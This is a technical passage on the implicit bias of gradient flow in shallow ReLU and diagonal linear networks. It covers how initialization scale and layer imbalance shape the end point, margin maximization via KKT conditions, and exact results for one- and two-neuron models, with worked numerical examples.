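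Zhao's example of a single input (1, 2) with label 1 shows how the end point depends on scale. This time, write each weight of the linear model as w_i = u_i² − v_i², with every u_i and v_i starting at α. The output is then zero at the start, whatever α is. Under gradient flow, w_i = 2α² sinh(s x_i), where s is a number that grows until the model fits the label. Solving for s gives:

| Starting value α | Final weights | Nearest simple rule |
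|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.199, 0.400) | almost the shortest fit, (0.2, 0.4) |
| 0.1 | (0.067, 0.467) | in between |
| 0.01 | (0.007, 0.496) | almost the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, (0, 0.5) |

Models of this kind are called diagonal linear networks. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) explains that, at any starting scale, if gradient flow reaches zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss fit that minimises a penalty known in closed form. As the starting weights are made larger, the penalty changes continuously from something like the sum of absolute values to something like the sum of squares. No comparable formula is known for ReLU networks, whose activation patterns can change during training.

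### Logistic loss: the late phase can override the start, slowly

With the logistic or exponential loss, the weights keep growing, so the starting weights become a shrinking share of them. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, proved that the starting weights can have no effect on the outcome. Unlike the network in the earlier sections, theirs has output weights fixed at ±1/√m and uses the leaky ReLU, max(z, γz) with γ between 0 and 1, whose slope is never zero. The inputs must be nearly orthogonal, which for Gaussian inputs requires a dimension of order n², up to logarithmic factors.

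Under these assumptions, gradient flow drives the loss to zero from any starting weights. In the limit, all neurons with a positive output weight are identical, and so are all neurons with a negative one, so the matrix of hidden weights has rank at most two. The limiting network separates the classes with a hyperplane, even if a network of its size could represent a more complicated boundary. This can help or hurt accuracy on new inputs. On noisy XOR data, where no hyperplane does better than chance, the limiting network misclassifies half of them.

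The influence of large starting weights disappears only in the limit of long training, and it fades very slowly. Let |θ|² be the sum of all squared weights in a ReLU network with both layers trained. Once the network classifies every example correctly, the loss is about exp(−γ'|θ|²), where γ' is the smallest y_k h(x_k) after rescaling the weights so that |θ| = 1. The loss falls roughly like 1/t in training time t, so |θ|² grows only like (log t)/γ'. On the three points, γ' is at most 0.29. If |θ|² starts at 100, it reaches 400 at t of order 10^50 with γ' = 0.29, and at about 10^25 with half that value. If |θ|² starts at 1, it grows well past its starting size almost at once.

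The experiments by Frei and colleagues fit this picture. They measured the stable rank of the hidden weights, which is the sum of their squares divided by the square of the largest singular value. It is close to 1 when all the neurons lie along one line. On synthetic data, the starting scale affected how far the rank fell more than extra training did. They then trained 512 ordinary ReLU neurons with biases on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for a million steps:

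| Start | Lowest stable rank |
|---|---|
| TensorFlow default | 74.0 |
| 50 times smaller | 3.25 |

The theorem doesn't cover this network or these data, so it doesn't imply that the default run would eventually reach rank two. Training and test accuracy were nearly the same for both sizes of starting weights, so a low rank made little difference to performance here. With the small starting weights, the rank began to rise again around when the network started to overfit.

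Frei and colleagues expected that some of these properties, such as the linear decision boundary, might fail for the ordinary ReLU. Since then, alignment theorems by Min and colleagues and by Boursier and Flammarion have covered ordinary ReLU networks with both layers trained, but only when the starting weights are small. These theorems describe the early part of training, while the 2022 theorem describes the network at the end.

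### Balance between the layers

One can also change a start without changing the network's output, by shifting size from a neuron's input weights to its output weight or back. The equations for w_j and a_j then give

du/dt = (a/|w|) (D − (u·D)u) and d(a|w|)/dt = (a² + |w|²) u·D

In the first equation, the turning speed is proportional to the ratio of the output weight to the length of the input vector. A neuron whose output weight is ten times as large as its input vector turns ten times as fast as a balanced neuron, and one with the opposite ratio turns a tenth as fast. The second equation is symmetric in the two layers, so the two unbalanced neurons grow at the same speed.

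Gradient flow conserves δ = a² − |w|², which makes the imbalance a permanent property of the neuron. Kunin and colleagues used this to distinguish three cases for ReLU networks:

- If δ is very negative, directions are almost frozen and the output weights do the fitting. The network is lazy even if its output starts out tiny. If there are too few neurons to fit the data this way, the neurons do turn, but only after a long delay.
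- If δ = 0 and the start is small, neurons turn first and grow afterwards, as in early alignment.
- If δ is large and positive and the neuron's output starts small, the neuron turns extremely fast. The activation patterns change a great deal although the weights move only a short distance.

Large positive imbalance (δ > 0) makes a linear network lazy, since turning the weights of a linear unit doesn't change which examples it responds to, whereas turning the weights of a ReLU unit does. Kunin and colleagues tested this by training a wide ReLU network to imitate a narrow one. With a small overall scale and δ > 0, the neurons aligned closely with those of the narrow network, and this initialization gave the lowest test loss. With the same overall scale and δ < 0, they didn't align at all.

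Imbalance can also determine which neurons fit the target. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, trained networks to match a single ReLU neuron, using Gaussian inputs and gradient flow on the average loss over all inputs. Eight neurons start in the same direction, each with a|w| = 1/8. If they have the same imbalance, they all turn to the target neuron's direction and contribute equally to the fit. If one neuron has δ = 32 and the other seven have δ = −32, the one neuron fits the target alone, and the contributions of the other seven shrink to zero. The two networks compute identical functions at the start of training and again at the end.

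With these numbers, the favoured neuron has a ratio a/|w| of about 256 and the others have a ratio of 1/256, so at first the favoured neuron turns about 65,000 times as fast for the same D. The slow neurons can't catch up later because the fast neuron removes the error that would have turned them. Wang's proof requires the common starting direction to be within 60° of the target and the imbalance to exceed a threshold that grows with the number of neurons.

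An unbalanced start can also let an output weight a change sign, but only if |a| is smaller than |w| at the start. In Boursier and Flammarion's example of three positively correlated points, small starts with |a| ≥ |w| never reach zero loss. From an unbalanced start, some output weights change sign during early alignment, which leaves neurons of both signs pointing in all directions, and training does reach zero loss. In another of their experiments, an unbalanced start still failed to reach zero loss.

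Shrinking both layers' starting weights together makes these effects fade. The imbalance between the layers affects the later stages of training only if it is comparable to the final squared size of the weights.

### Which examples a neuron starts on

No choice of scale can make up for starting directions that miss the right activation patterns. For orthogonal inputs, Boursier and colleagues proved that gradient flow approaches the minimum-norm interpolator as the scale λ of the starting weights goes to zero, provided that at least one positive-output neuron starts active on all the positive examples and at least one negative-output neuron on all the negative ones. They say this condition is also necessary. The reason is that a neuron that is inactive on an example during early alignment can't become active on it, since no other example pushes it in that direction.

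A neuron with a random direction and sign has probability 2^−(p+1) of having a positive output weight and being active on all p orthogonal positive examples. That is one in 2,048 neurons with 10 positive examples, and about one in two million with 20. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that, with up to roughly 2^n neurons, training with high probability does not reach the minimum-norm interpolator, even as λ goes to zero. The requirement is much easier to meet when the classes are well separated, because a neuron with a positive output weight then needs to start active on only one positive example. Networks with only two neurons can fail from an unlucky start at any scale.

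### Between the two limits

Many of the exact results for ReLU networks concern the limit λ → 0, including the finite list of functions that Maennel and colleagues found and the minimum-norm result for orthogonal data. Even for diagonal linear networks, some recent theory covers only this limit. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) acknowledges that such small starting weights are impractical, and its simulations begin at 10^−60, which requires special high-precision arithmetic.

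Other theorems, such as the alignment theorem of Boursier and Flammarion, hold for small but finite starting weights. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* gives the required size explicitly. To reach an error proportional to ε, each neuron's |a||w| must start at a constant times ε⁴/√m, so halving the error requires starting weights about four times smaller. The theorem doesn't need a balanced start, but it covers only a very simple problem, a linear target with Gaussian inputs. In that problem, the average pull of the target on a neuron is the same whatever its activation pattern, so no neuron gets stuck or dies.

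This theorem also shows that the starting weights still matter after the neurons align. All neurons with the same output sign end up pointing almost the same way, so the total squared weight is the same however their combined output is divided among them. The starting weights determine each neuron's final share, which is proportional to (|a| + c)², where c is the component of w along the neuron's target direction and both |a| and c are measured at the start. For example, if two neurons start with |a| = |w| = λ, one pointing along the target direction and the other perpendicular to it, the first ends up with four times the share of the second.

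For general data, there is no comparable theory of ReLU networks when mλ² is of order one, where the neurons' turning and growth overlap. Boursier and Flammarion suspect that this range may be the best in practice, since training from small weights may not reach zero loss and training from large weights can generalise poorly. They also say it is harder to analyse than either extreme.

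## Classification: from separating directions to maximum margin

With the logistic and exponential losses, the weights keep growing after the network gets every label right. The neurons can keep turning as they grow, so the directions set by early alignment may change. The final directions satisfy the first-order conditions of a margin-maximization problem. On some datasets these conditions guarantee the largest possible margin, but on others gradient flow can end with less than half that margin.

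### The margin problem

Let θ be the list of all weights and q_k = y_k h(x_k) the margin of example k. Doubling the weights quadruples every margin, so the useful quantity is the normalised margin, which is the smallest q_k divided by |θ|². It depends only on the direction of θ. Making it as large as possible is the same as solving

minimise ½|θ|² subject to y_k h(x_k) ≥ 1 for every k

because the shortest θ in a given direction that meets the constraints has |θ|² equal to one over the normalised margin.

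Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, related gradient flow to this problem for networks of any depth without biases. Their theorem assumes that the loss falls below a threshold at some time. For the exponential loss, the condition is that the sum of exp(−q_k) is less than 1. This is slightly stronger than requiring every training example to be classified correctly, because a network can do that with margins too small to meet the condition. Once the loss is below the threshold, it tends to zero and |θ| tends to infinity. Every limit point of θ/|θ| is then the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem, that is, a point satisfying its first-order (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions.

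Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved under similar assumptions that the direction of θ converges. Lyu and Li had built a smooth function with the same scaling property on which the direction of gradient flow circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky's proof rules out such circling for functions built from the usual network layers.

For the network with one hidden layer, the KKT conditions ask for multipliers λ_k ≥ 0 such that

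w_j = a_j Σ λ_k y_k x_k, summed over the examples on which neuron j is active

a_j = Σ λ_k y_k max(0, w_j·x_k), summed over all examples

λ_k = 0 unless y_k h(x_k) = 1

If an example lies exactly on a neuron's boundary, the first sum may include any fraction of its term between 0 and 1.

The first two conditions together give |w_j|² = a_j², so the limit is balanced even if the start was not. For a neuron that isn't zero in the limit, the first condition becomes

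u_j = s_j Σ λ_k y_k x_k

This has the same form as the condition for an extremal direction, except that the multipliers λ_k replace the equal weights of early training. Every active example contributes to the sum during early alignment, with a strength set by its length, but only the support examples, those with margin exactly 1, still contribute at the end. The sum must also have length 1 for every surviving neuron, so a group of neurons can't keep a share of the weights if its examples give a shorter sum than another group's.

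### Why the margin grows

Lyu and Li's main step is short enough to give in full for one hidden layer. Let 𝓛 be the sum of exp(−q_k), and suppose 𝓛 < 1. Each term is at most 𝓛, so each q_k is at least log(1/𝓛). Since q_k grows with the square of the weights, θ·∇q_k = 2q_k, and therefore

θ·dθ/dt = 2 Σ exp(−q_k) q_k ≥ 2𝓛 log(1/𝓛)

The loss falls at the rate |dθ/dt|², which is at least the squared speed along θ itself:

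−d𝓛/dt ≥ (θ·dθ/dt)²/|θ|²

Dividing the second line by 𝓛 log(1/𝓛) and using the first gives

d/dt log log(1/𝓛) ≥ 2(θ·dθ/dt)/|θ|² = d/dt log|θ|²

So log(1/𝓛)/|θ|² never decreases. It is a smoothed version of the normalised margin, and the two differ by at most (log n)/|θ|², which goes to zero as the weights grow.

The second inequality leaves out the part of the motion that turns θ, so the smoothed margin strictly increases whenever θ turns. The smoothed margin also has an upper limit, so the turning must slow toward zero. Lyu and Li show that the points where it has almost stopped are approximate KKT points. For finite steps, they need activations smoother than the ReLU.

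With one hidden layer, the loss falls like 1/(t log t) and |θ| grows only like √(log t). When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a constant step size, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. A step size that increased as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012, with a loss below 10^−800.

### Orthogonally separable data

The KKT theorem doesn't identify which KKT point the flow approaches. *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data* (Phuong and Lampert, 2021) answers this for orthogonally separable data, where any two examples with the same label have a positive inner product and any two with different labels have an inner product of zero or less. Every example can then serve as a linear separator for all the others. Min and colleagues use the same condition in their alignment theorem, but require the inner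 product to be negative when the labels differ.

Let w₊ be the shortest vector with w·x ≥ 1 for every positive example x, and w₋ the shortest vector with w·x ≥ 1 for every negative example x. These are the class-wise max-margin vectors. Each depends on only one class, unlike the max-margin vector of a linear classifier.

Phuong and Lampert study gradient flow on the logistic loss from a balanced start close to zero, assuming that the support examples of each class span the whole input space. For almost all such datasets, with probability at least 1 − 2^−m, each hidden weight vector, divided by the norm of the whole hidden weight matrix, converges to a non-negative multiple of w₊ or w₋. Neurons with a positive output weight go to w₊ and those with a negative one go to w₋, except for neurons that die and shrink to nothing relative to the rest. Two neurons can compute the limiting function,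 however wide the network is.

The proof joins early alignment to the late phase:

- On orthogonally separable data, G has exactly one peak and one valley on the sphere. At the peak a neuron is active on all the positive examples and on no negative one, and at the valley the reverse holds.
- A neuron that reaches its pattern never leaves it. As in the theorem of Min and colleagues, this follows from the signs of the labels and inner products alone, so it holds however the errors change.
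- From then on the network consists of two linear networks that share no examples. An earlier theorem by Ji and Telgarsky on linear networks gives the max-margin direction for each.
- The squared weights of both groups grow like log t, so neither group becomes negligible next to the other.

With probability 1 − 2^−m, at least one neuron survives, but one of the two groups may still be empty, and then the network never fits the corresponding class. Each neuron joins a given group with probability at least 1/4, so both groups are non-empty with probability at least 1 − 2(3/4)^m, which is over 99 percent for 20 neurons.

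Phuong and Lampert trained a network of 100 neurons on 500 orthogonally separable points in 20 dimensions, using stochastic gradient descent and small, unbalanced initial weights. After training, the hidden weight matrix had only two singular values clearly above zero, and most neurons had a cosine above 0.9 with their predicted direction. A four-layer residual network trained on the same data also had weight matrices of rank two.

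Raw images rarely satisfy the data assumption, but Phuong and Lampert found that a deeper network can learn features that satisfy it in its last layers. They trained a network with six convolutional layers and two fully connected layers to distinguish the digits 0 and 1. The features became more separated from layer to layer, and by the seventh layer they were orthogonally separable. The weights of the first fully connected layer matched the theory only roughly, with perhaps five or ten significant singular values.

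*Neural collapse* is a pattern that often appears late in classifier training, in which the last hidden layer represents all examples of a class in nearly the same way. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* derives a version of it from the same two phases. For two classes, the theorem requires strictly negative inner products between examples of different classes, a small balanced initialization and at least one suitable starting neuron per class. It also requires that no positive-output neuron start exactly along the sum of the negative examples, and no negative-output neuron exactly along the sum of the positive ones. It does not assume that the support examples span the space.

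An example's feature vector is the vector of hidden outputs it produces. After early alignment, examples with different labels activate different neurons, so their feature vectors are perpendicular. In the limit, the feature vectors within each class also lie along a single line, although their lengths can differ. The theorem also gives each group's share of the squared weights. Let γ_k be the largest margin a unit vector can have on class k, where the margin is the vector's smallest inner product with the examples in that class. The share of class k is proportional to 1/γ_k, so the class that is harder to fit gets more weight.

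With more than two classes, the output weights of a neuron form a vector that turns together with the input weights, and the theorem needs stronger assumptions. For three classes, they require any two examples of the same class to lie within about 35° of each other. Each neuron's starting weights must also favour one class.

### The three points again

The points x1 = (1, 0) and x2 = (2, 2) with label +1 and x3 = (−1, −1) with label −1 are orthogonally separable. Each class has only one support example, so Phuong and Lampert's theorem doesn't apply, but the two-class theorem on neural collapse does.

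For the positive class, w₊ = (1, 0), because w·x1 ≥ 1 requires a first entry of at least 1, and (1, 0) already gives w·x2 = 2. For the negative class, w₋ = (−1/2, −1/2). The balanced network that attains margin 1 on x1 and x3 has |θ|² = 2 for the positive group and √2 for the negative group, 3.41 in total. The normalised margin is therefore 0.293, and 59 percent of the squared weight is in the positive group.

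No network of any width can fit these points with margin 1 and a smaller |θ|². A neuron can change the output at x_k by at most |a_j||w_j||x_k|. Fitting x1 with margin 1 therefore requires positive-output neurons whose products |a_j||w_j| sum to at least 1, and fitting x3 requires negative-output neurons whose products sum to at least 1/√2. Since a_j² + |w_j|² ≥ 2|a_j||w_j|, |θ|² is at least 2(1 + 1/√2) ≈ 3.41.

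Early alignment turns the positive-output neurons to the direction (3, 2)/√13. There, with the best split of weight between the groups, the normalised margin is 0.262, or 89 percent of the maximum. The neurons have to turn another 33.7° to reach the maximum. They do so because a weight vector along (3, 2) gives an output on x2 that is 10/3 times its output on x1, so they fit x2 much sooner. Under the exponential loss, x2 soon contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

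For a vanishingly small start, we can follow the turn by solving the equations numerically for a single neuron that represents the whole positive group:

| Output on x1 | Output on x2 | Angle of the positive-output neurons |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | near 0 | 33.7° |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 25.6° |
| 4.1 | 10.5 | 14.9° |
| 16 | 37 | 7.6° |
| 235 | 487 | 2.0° |
| limit | limit | 0° |

With the averaged exponential loss, the fourth row corresponds to a training time of about 10^6 and the fifth to about 10^100. Only x2 can change the second entry of the group's weight vector, so this entry levels off at about 0.53 once x2's contribution to the gradient becomes negligible. The first entry grows like √(log t), so the angle shrinks like 1/√(log t). This is eventually slower than the linear model's rate of log log t/log t on the same points, because the hidden and output weights each supply half of the growth.

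The limiting direction can also be a poor guide to the network's output on new inputs. A neuron pointing along (1, 0) outputs zero on the input (0, 1), but the network's output there is about 2.2 at time 10^6 and keeps growing like √(log t). It becomes negligible only relative to the output on x1, which grows like log t.

### KKT points that are not maxima

On the three points, gradient flow reaches the largest margin that any network can have, but this is not guaranteed in general. KKT conditions guarantee an optimum when the constraints are linear, and here the constraints involve products of weights and a ReLU. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives a simple example in which the flow ends at a KKT point that isn't even a local optimum.

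Take x1 = (1, 1/4) and x2 = (−1, 1/4), both with label +1, and a network with two neurons. Suppose the first neuron has a positive output weight and starts active on both points, while the second starts inactive on both. The second neuron is dead, so it never moves. The first neuron's direction converges to (0, 1), because the two points eventually pull it sideways with equal strength in opposite directions, and the loss tends to zero. Rescaled to margin 1, the limit has w_1 = (0, 2) and a_1 = 2, so |θ|² = 8.

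One neuron along x1 and another along x2 would reach margin 1 with |θ|² = 3.88, the smallest possible value. The maximum normalised margin is therefore 0.258, but the flow's is only 0.125.

A small change improves the solution. If we move w_1 from (0, 2) to (c, 2 − 4c) for a small c > 0, the output on x1 stays at 1, the output on x2 drops to 1 − 4c, and |θ|² falls by about 16c. The second neuron can supply the missing 4c on x2 while adding only about 7.8c to |θ|². Gradient flow can't make this change because the second neuron has zero gradient. Replacing 1/4 by a smaller number makes the gap between the flow's |θ|² and the optimum as large as we like. With 0.01, the flow ends at |θ|² = 200 and the optimum is still about 4.

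Vardi and colleagues note that their starting condition holds with constant probability under standard random initialisation. For these two points, that probability is about 0.6 percent if the starting directions are uniform on the circle, because a neuron is active on both points only if its direction lies in a 28° arc.

Early alignment suggests that wide networks are much less likely to fail on this dataset. G has peaks along x1 and x2, and a lower one between them at (0, 1). Neurons at the outer peaks grow about twice as fast as those at the middle peak, so if the initialization is small enough, they fit the data while the middle neurons are still tiny. The length condition on surviving neurons then excludes the middle neurons from the limit. Failure requires that no positive-output neuron reaches one of the outer peaks.

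Vardi and colleagues also looked for conditions under which such failures can't happen:

- In fully connected linear networks of any depth, the flow always converges in direction to a global optimum of the margin problem, once the loss is below the threshold.
- In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the limit is a local optimum if no neuron receives an input of exactly zero from any training example. Near such a point the activation patterns don't change, and within a fixed set of patterns the problem is equivalent to a convex one. The limit may still not be a global optimum, because another set of patterns may allow a larger margin.
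- It isn't enough to assume that every neuron has non-zero weights. They construct a network of four ReLU neurons that meets this condition and still converges to a point that is not a local optimum, although only from a specially chosen start.

### Symmetric data and three added points

In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021), Lyu, Li and colleagues proved that the flow does reach the global maximum when the data is linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every x in the dataset, −x is also there with the opposite label. They use the leaky ReLU, φ(z) = max(z, γz), and train both layers with the logistic loss.

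Symmetry simplifies both the start and the end of training. Since φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + γ)z, the function G is linear, so a neuron's target direction no longer depends on its activation pattern. Early in training, every neuron with a positive output weight turns towards the average of the y_k x_k, and every neuron with a negative output weight turns in the opposite direction. For the end of training, Lyu and colleagues show that every network with the largest normalised margin is a linear classifier pointing along w*, the max-margin direction of the linear model. Their argument replaces each neuron with weights (a, w) by a suitably scaled pair (a, w) and (−a, −w), which makes the network linear without reducing the normalised margin.

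Under further technical conditions, a small enough random initialization leads to this classifier with probability at least 1 − 2^−(m−1), which is the probability that the output weights have both signs.

The KKT conditions alone are not enough to prove this result. For two neurons, there are exactly three KKT directions. In one, the neurons point along w* and −w* with equal size, and in each of the other two, only one neuron is non-zero. If γ = 1/2, the single neuron's normalised margin is only two thirds of the pair's, because its outputs are halved on one class. Lyu and colleagues had to follow the whole training path from the start to rule out the single-neuron directions.

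Adding three points with label +1 to any linearly separable dataset can stop training from maximising the margin. One point is a long vector Hw*, and the other two are εw* + Kv and εw* − Kv, where v is a unit vector perpendicular to w*, ε is small and K is large. With probability at least 1 − 2^−m, training from a small balanced start then produces a network that computes a positive multiple of φ(w*·x). Its decision boundary is linear, and its normalised margin is not the largest possible.

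The growth rates from early alignment help explain this. The long vector dominates G, so positive-output neurons turn roughly to w* and negative-output neurons to −w*. The negative-output neurons respond to the long vector only with the smaller slope γ, so they grow more slowly and become negligible. The positive-output neurons can classify all the examples on their own, because a leaky neuron returns negative values on the negative examples.

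Like the pair in the example by Vardi and colleagues, the other two points are nearly opposite, have the same label, and determine the margin. Two neurons pointing in different directions could fit them with a small weight norm, but the flow fits both with neurons along w*.

### Two close points with opposite labels

In the positive results above, neurons end early training with activation patterns that suit the labels. Wang and Ma (2023), in *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks*, analysed a case in which the positive-output neurons have the wrong pattern at first and the patterns change twice more. The dataset has p copies of a unit vector x₊ with label +1 for every copy of a unit vector x₋ with label −1, and the angle Δ between the vectors is small. The loss is exponential. The output weights stay fixed, half positive and half negative,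 and the hidden weights start much smaller than these.

In the first phase, the live positive-output neurons align with p x₊ − x₋. The inner product of this vector with x₋ is p cos Δ − 1, which Wang and Ma assume to be positive, so these neurons are active on both points and don't separate them. The live negative-output neurons become perpendicular to x₊ and stay active on x₋ alone. The other neurons die.

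The network now classifies every example as positive, so its accuracy is p/(1 + p). Accuracy stays at this level for a time proportional to p/Δ², so halving the angle Δ makes the plateau four times as long. In a run with p = 4 and Δ = 12°, alignment was over by time 200 and the third phase began at around time 50,000. Accuracy was 80 percent for most of the time between.

On this dataset, only the negative-output neurons separate the points after early alignment. Once the network classifies every point correctly, the positive-output neurons quickly switch off on x₋. Both groups then separate the points, and for a while they change only in length. In the last phase, the negative-output neurons switch on again on x₊ and stay active on both points permanently, so they no longer separate them. Wang and Ma saw similar phases when they added noise to the inputs. Their proof requires the ratio of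 the initial hidden weights to the initial output weights to be at most of order Δ^8, which is about 4 × 10^−6 for Δ = 12°.

The final direction also depends on the random start, through the ratio of live positive-output neurons to live negative-output neurons. Given the activation patterns of the last phase, this ratio and Δ determine the directions through the KKT conditions, which cover only the hidden weights because the output weights are fixed. At Δ = 12°, the negative-output neurons end 87° from x₊ if the ratio is 1.5 and 79° if it is 3.

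Wang and Ma prove that the limit is not even a local maximum of the margin. One reason is that the flow never moves dead neurons, since they have no gradient. Because the output weights are fixed, giving a dead neuron a small length ε in a useful direction would raise the margin by order ε and add only ε² to the squared weights.

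## One and two neurons: what is known exactly

With the squared loss, gradient flow on a linear model that starts at zero ends at the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly. This rule fails for a single ReLU neuron, and Shamir and Vardi (2020) proved in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* that no other function of the weights can replace length in it.

Most results in this section assume that each output weight is fixed at +1 or −1 and only the hidden weights are trained, so there is no long plateau during which neurons change direction.

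### One neuron with a strictly increasing activation

For one neuron h(x) = σ(w·x) whose activation σ always increases, such as the leaky ReLU, the loss is zero exactly when w·x_k = σ⁻¹(y_k) for every example. These equations are linear in w, and gradient flow still moves w only along linear combinations of the examples. The argument for linear regression therefore applies, so if the flow reaches zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss vector nearest to its start.

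If the output weight a is trained too, the flow follows a different path, but for a leaky ReLU neuron a function that describes the end point still exists. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, found it by changing the speed at which the flow runs along its path. This doesn't affect where the path ends, and with the right speed the equations become solvable. For a balanced start with a > 0, their method shows that the product p = aw ends at the zero-loss point that minimises

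|p|^(3/2) − (3/2) |p_0|^(1/2) u_0·p

where p_0 is the starting value of p and u_0 is its direction. With a tiny start the second term is negligible, and the flow ends at the shortest p.

### Three points that no function of the weights can describe

The ReLU outputs zero on a whole half-space, so an example with label 0 requires only that w·x ≤ 0. Such an example can change the weights for part of training and then become inactive, and its effect can remain in the final weights. The shortest solution, however, is unaffected by any label-0 example for which it gives w·x < 0.

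Shamir and Vardi use three points in three dimensions:

- x1 = (3, −1, 0) with label 16
- x2 = (4, 2, 0) with label 18
- x3 = (0, γ, γ) with label 0, where γ ≥ 0 is a number we can choose

The labels of x1 and x2 force w = (5, −1, s). For any γ, every s ≤ 0 gives zero loss, and the shortest solution has s = 0.

Gradient flow starts at w = 0. (Shamir and Vardi set the ReLU's derivative at zero to 1 here, since otherwise the neuron would never move.) At first w moves along 16x1 + 18x2 = (120, 20, 0), so its second entry becomes positive and the neuron is active on x3. Since x3 has label 0, it pushes w away from itself, which makes the third entry negative. Later the second entry falls towards −1 and the neuron becomes inactive on x3. Neither x1 nor x2 can change the third entry, so it keeps the value it has at that moment:

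| γ | Final third entry s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | about −0.04 |
| 2 | about −0.11 |
| 5 | about −0.21 |

These deviations are small, but they are enough to rule out every function of the weights. Even for γ = 5, the final vector is less than 0.1 percent longer than the shortest solution.

Suppose there were a function R(w) such that the flow always ended at a zero-loss solution with the smallest R. The end points for γ = 0 and γ = 1 are (5, −1, 0) and (5, −1, −c), with c about 0.04. Both lie on the half-line s ≤ 0, where every point has zero loss for both datasets. Each end point must therefore have the smallest R on the half-line, so R is the same at both.

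Rotating the dataset rotates the path, and multiplying the labels by a positive number multiplies the path by the same number. The conclusion therefore holds for any vector w and any perpendicular v whose length is c/√26 times that of w: R(w) = R(w + v), and no point on the ray from w through w + v has a smaller R.

Two nearby vectors of equal length can reach a common point if we add to each a suitable vector perpendicular to it, so R is equal at both. A chain of such pairs connects any two vectors of the same length, so R depends only on length. R also can't decrease as the length grows, since the ray from w contains vectors of every greater length. But each step from w to w + v makes the vector a little longer and leaves R unchanged, so R takes the same value at arbitrarily large lengths. Since R never decreases, it must be the same for every nonzero w, and so it predicts nothing. Adding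 zeros to the inputs extends the proof to more than three dimensions.

The proof applies only when R is a function of the weights alone. If R may also depend on the data, one can always choose the function that is 0 at the point where the flow ends and 1 everywhere else, but this choice is useless. Shamir and Vardi suggest looking for functions that depend on the data in a simple way, or for approximate descriptions.

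They give an approximate description themselves. Let w* be any zero-loss solution. Under gradient flow on the summed loss, the squared distance to w* changes at the rate

d/dt ½|w − w*|² = −Σ (σ(w·x_k) − σ(w*·x_k)) σ′(w·x_k) (w·x_k − w*·x_k)

Since σ never decreases, the two differences in each term have the same sign or one of them is zero, so no term of the sum is negative. The flow therefore never moves away from any zero-loss solution. If w* is the zero-loss solution nearest to the start, the final point is at most as far from w* as the start was. By the triangle inequality, the final point is then at most twice as far from the start as w* is. When the flow starts at zero and reaches zero loss, the final weight vector is thus at most twice as long as the shortest zero-loss solution.

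When the output weight a is also trained, gradient flow from a nearly zero start ends with |a| = |w|, so a function R can express this balance. Shamir and Vardi show that no such function can express anything else about one hidden ReLU neuron, but their proof relies on an assumption they checked only by simulation. They trained on the three points with γ = 5, starting from output weights between 1 and 10^−5, and the third entry of aw seemed to approach a negative limit as the initial output weight shrank.

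### One neuron for each class

One ReLU neuron with a positive output weight can't fit negative labels. Lai and colleagues also analyse the network

h(x) = max(0, w₊·x) − max(0, w₋·x)

which can fit labels of both signs. They train w₊ and w₋ by gradient descent with finite steps, on the squared loss summed over the examples. The labels can be any numbers whose absolute values lie between fixed positive bounds. The inputs are random and high-dimensional. In the isotropic case, where each of the d coordinates has variance 1, every input has squared length close to d, while the inner product of two different inputs is only of order √d.

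The proof describes each neuron by two lists of numbers. The primal variables β_i = w·x_i determine which examples the neuron is active on. The dual variables α_i are the coefficients in w = Σ α_i x_i. (Any part of w perpendicular to all the examples never changes, so we can leave it out.) If s is the neuron's output sign and η the step size, one step of gradient descent does the following:

- If β_i > 0, then α_i increases by η s (y_i − h(x_i)).
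- If β_i ≤ 0, then α_i stays the same.

Tracking α_i and β_i is useful because β_i is nearly equal to d α_i in high dimensions. Whether the neuron is active on an example therefore depends almost entirely on that example's own coefficient α_i.

Suppose both neurons start with small positive β_i on every example. The outputs are close to zero, so after one step the positive neuron has α_i ≈ η y_i. This coefficient has the same sign as the label, so the neuron stays active on examples with positive labels and becomes inactive on those with negative labels, whose coefficients then freeze. The negative neuron does the opposite.

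Lai and colleagues prove that this pattern lasts for the rest of training. An example whose label matches the neuron's sign stays active because the effect of its own error outweighs the combined effect of the other examples. A sufficiently negative coefficient keeps β_i negative, so that coefficient stays fixed. From the first step on, each neuron therefore separates the two classes and trains as a linear model on one of them, ending at the weights that fit that class and are nearest to its weights after that step.

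The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−cn) for a constant c, under these conditions:

- The dimension d is at least a large constant times n², and larger still if the labels differ a lot in size.
- Each β_i starts positive and below a small fraction of the smallest label.
- The step size lies between two constants divided by d.

### How close this is to the shortest fit

The shortest fit also has a neuron for each class, but Lai and colleagues prove that gradient descent doesn't reach it exactly. For isotropic data, the distance between the final w₊ and the w₊ of the shortest fit is of order √(n₋/d), where n₋ is the number of negative examples. For w₋, the number of positive examples replaces n₋. With a single positive neuron and only positive labels, the distance is zero.

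The size of the gap comes from the frozen coefficients, which leave a term of about η y_j x_j in w₊ for each negative example. With η = c/d for some c below 1, each term has length about c|y_j|/√d, and the n₋ nearly perpendicular terms add up to a vector of length proportional to √(n₋/d). These terms are almost absent from the shortest fit, because on the negative examples it only has to satisfy w₊·x_j ≤ 0, and a sum over the positive examples nearly does so already.

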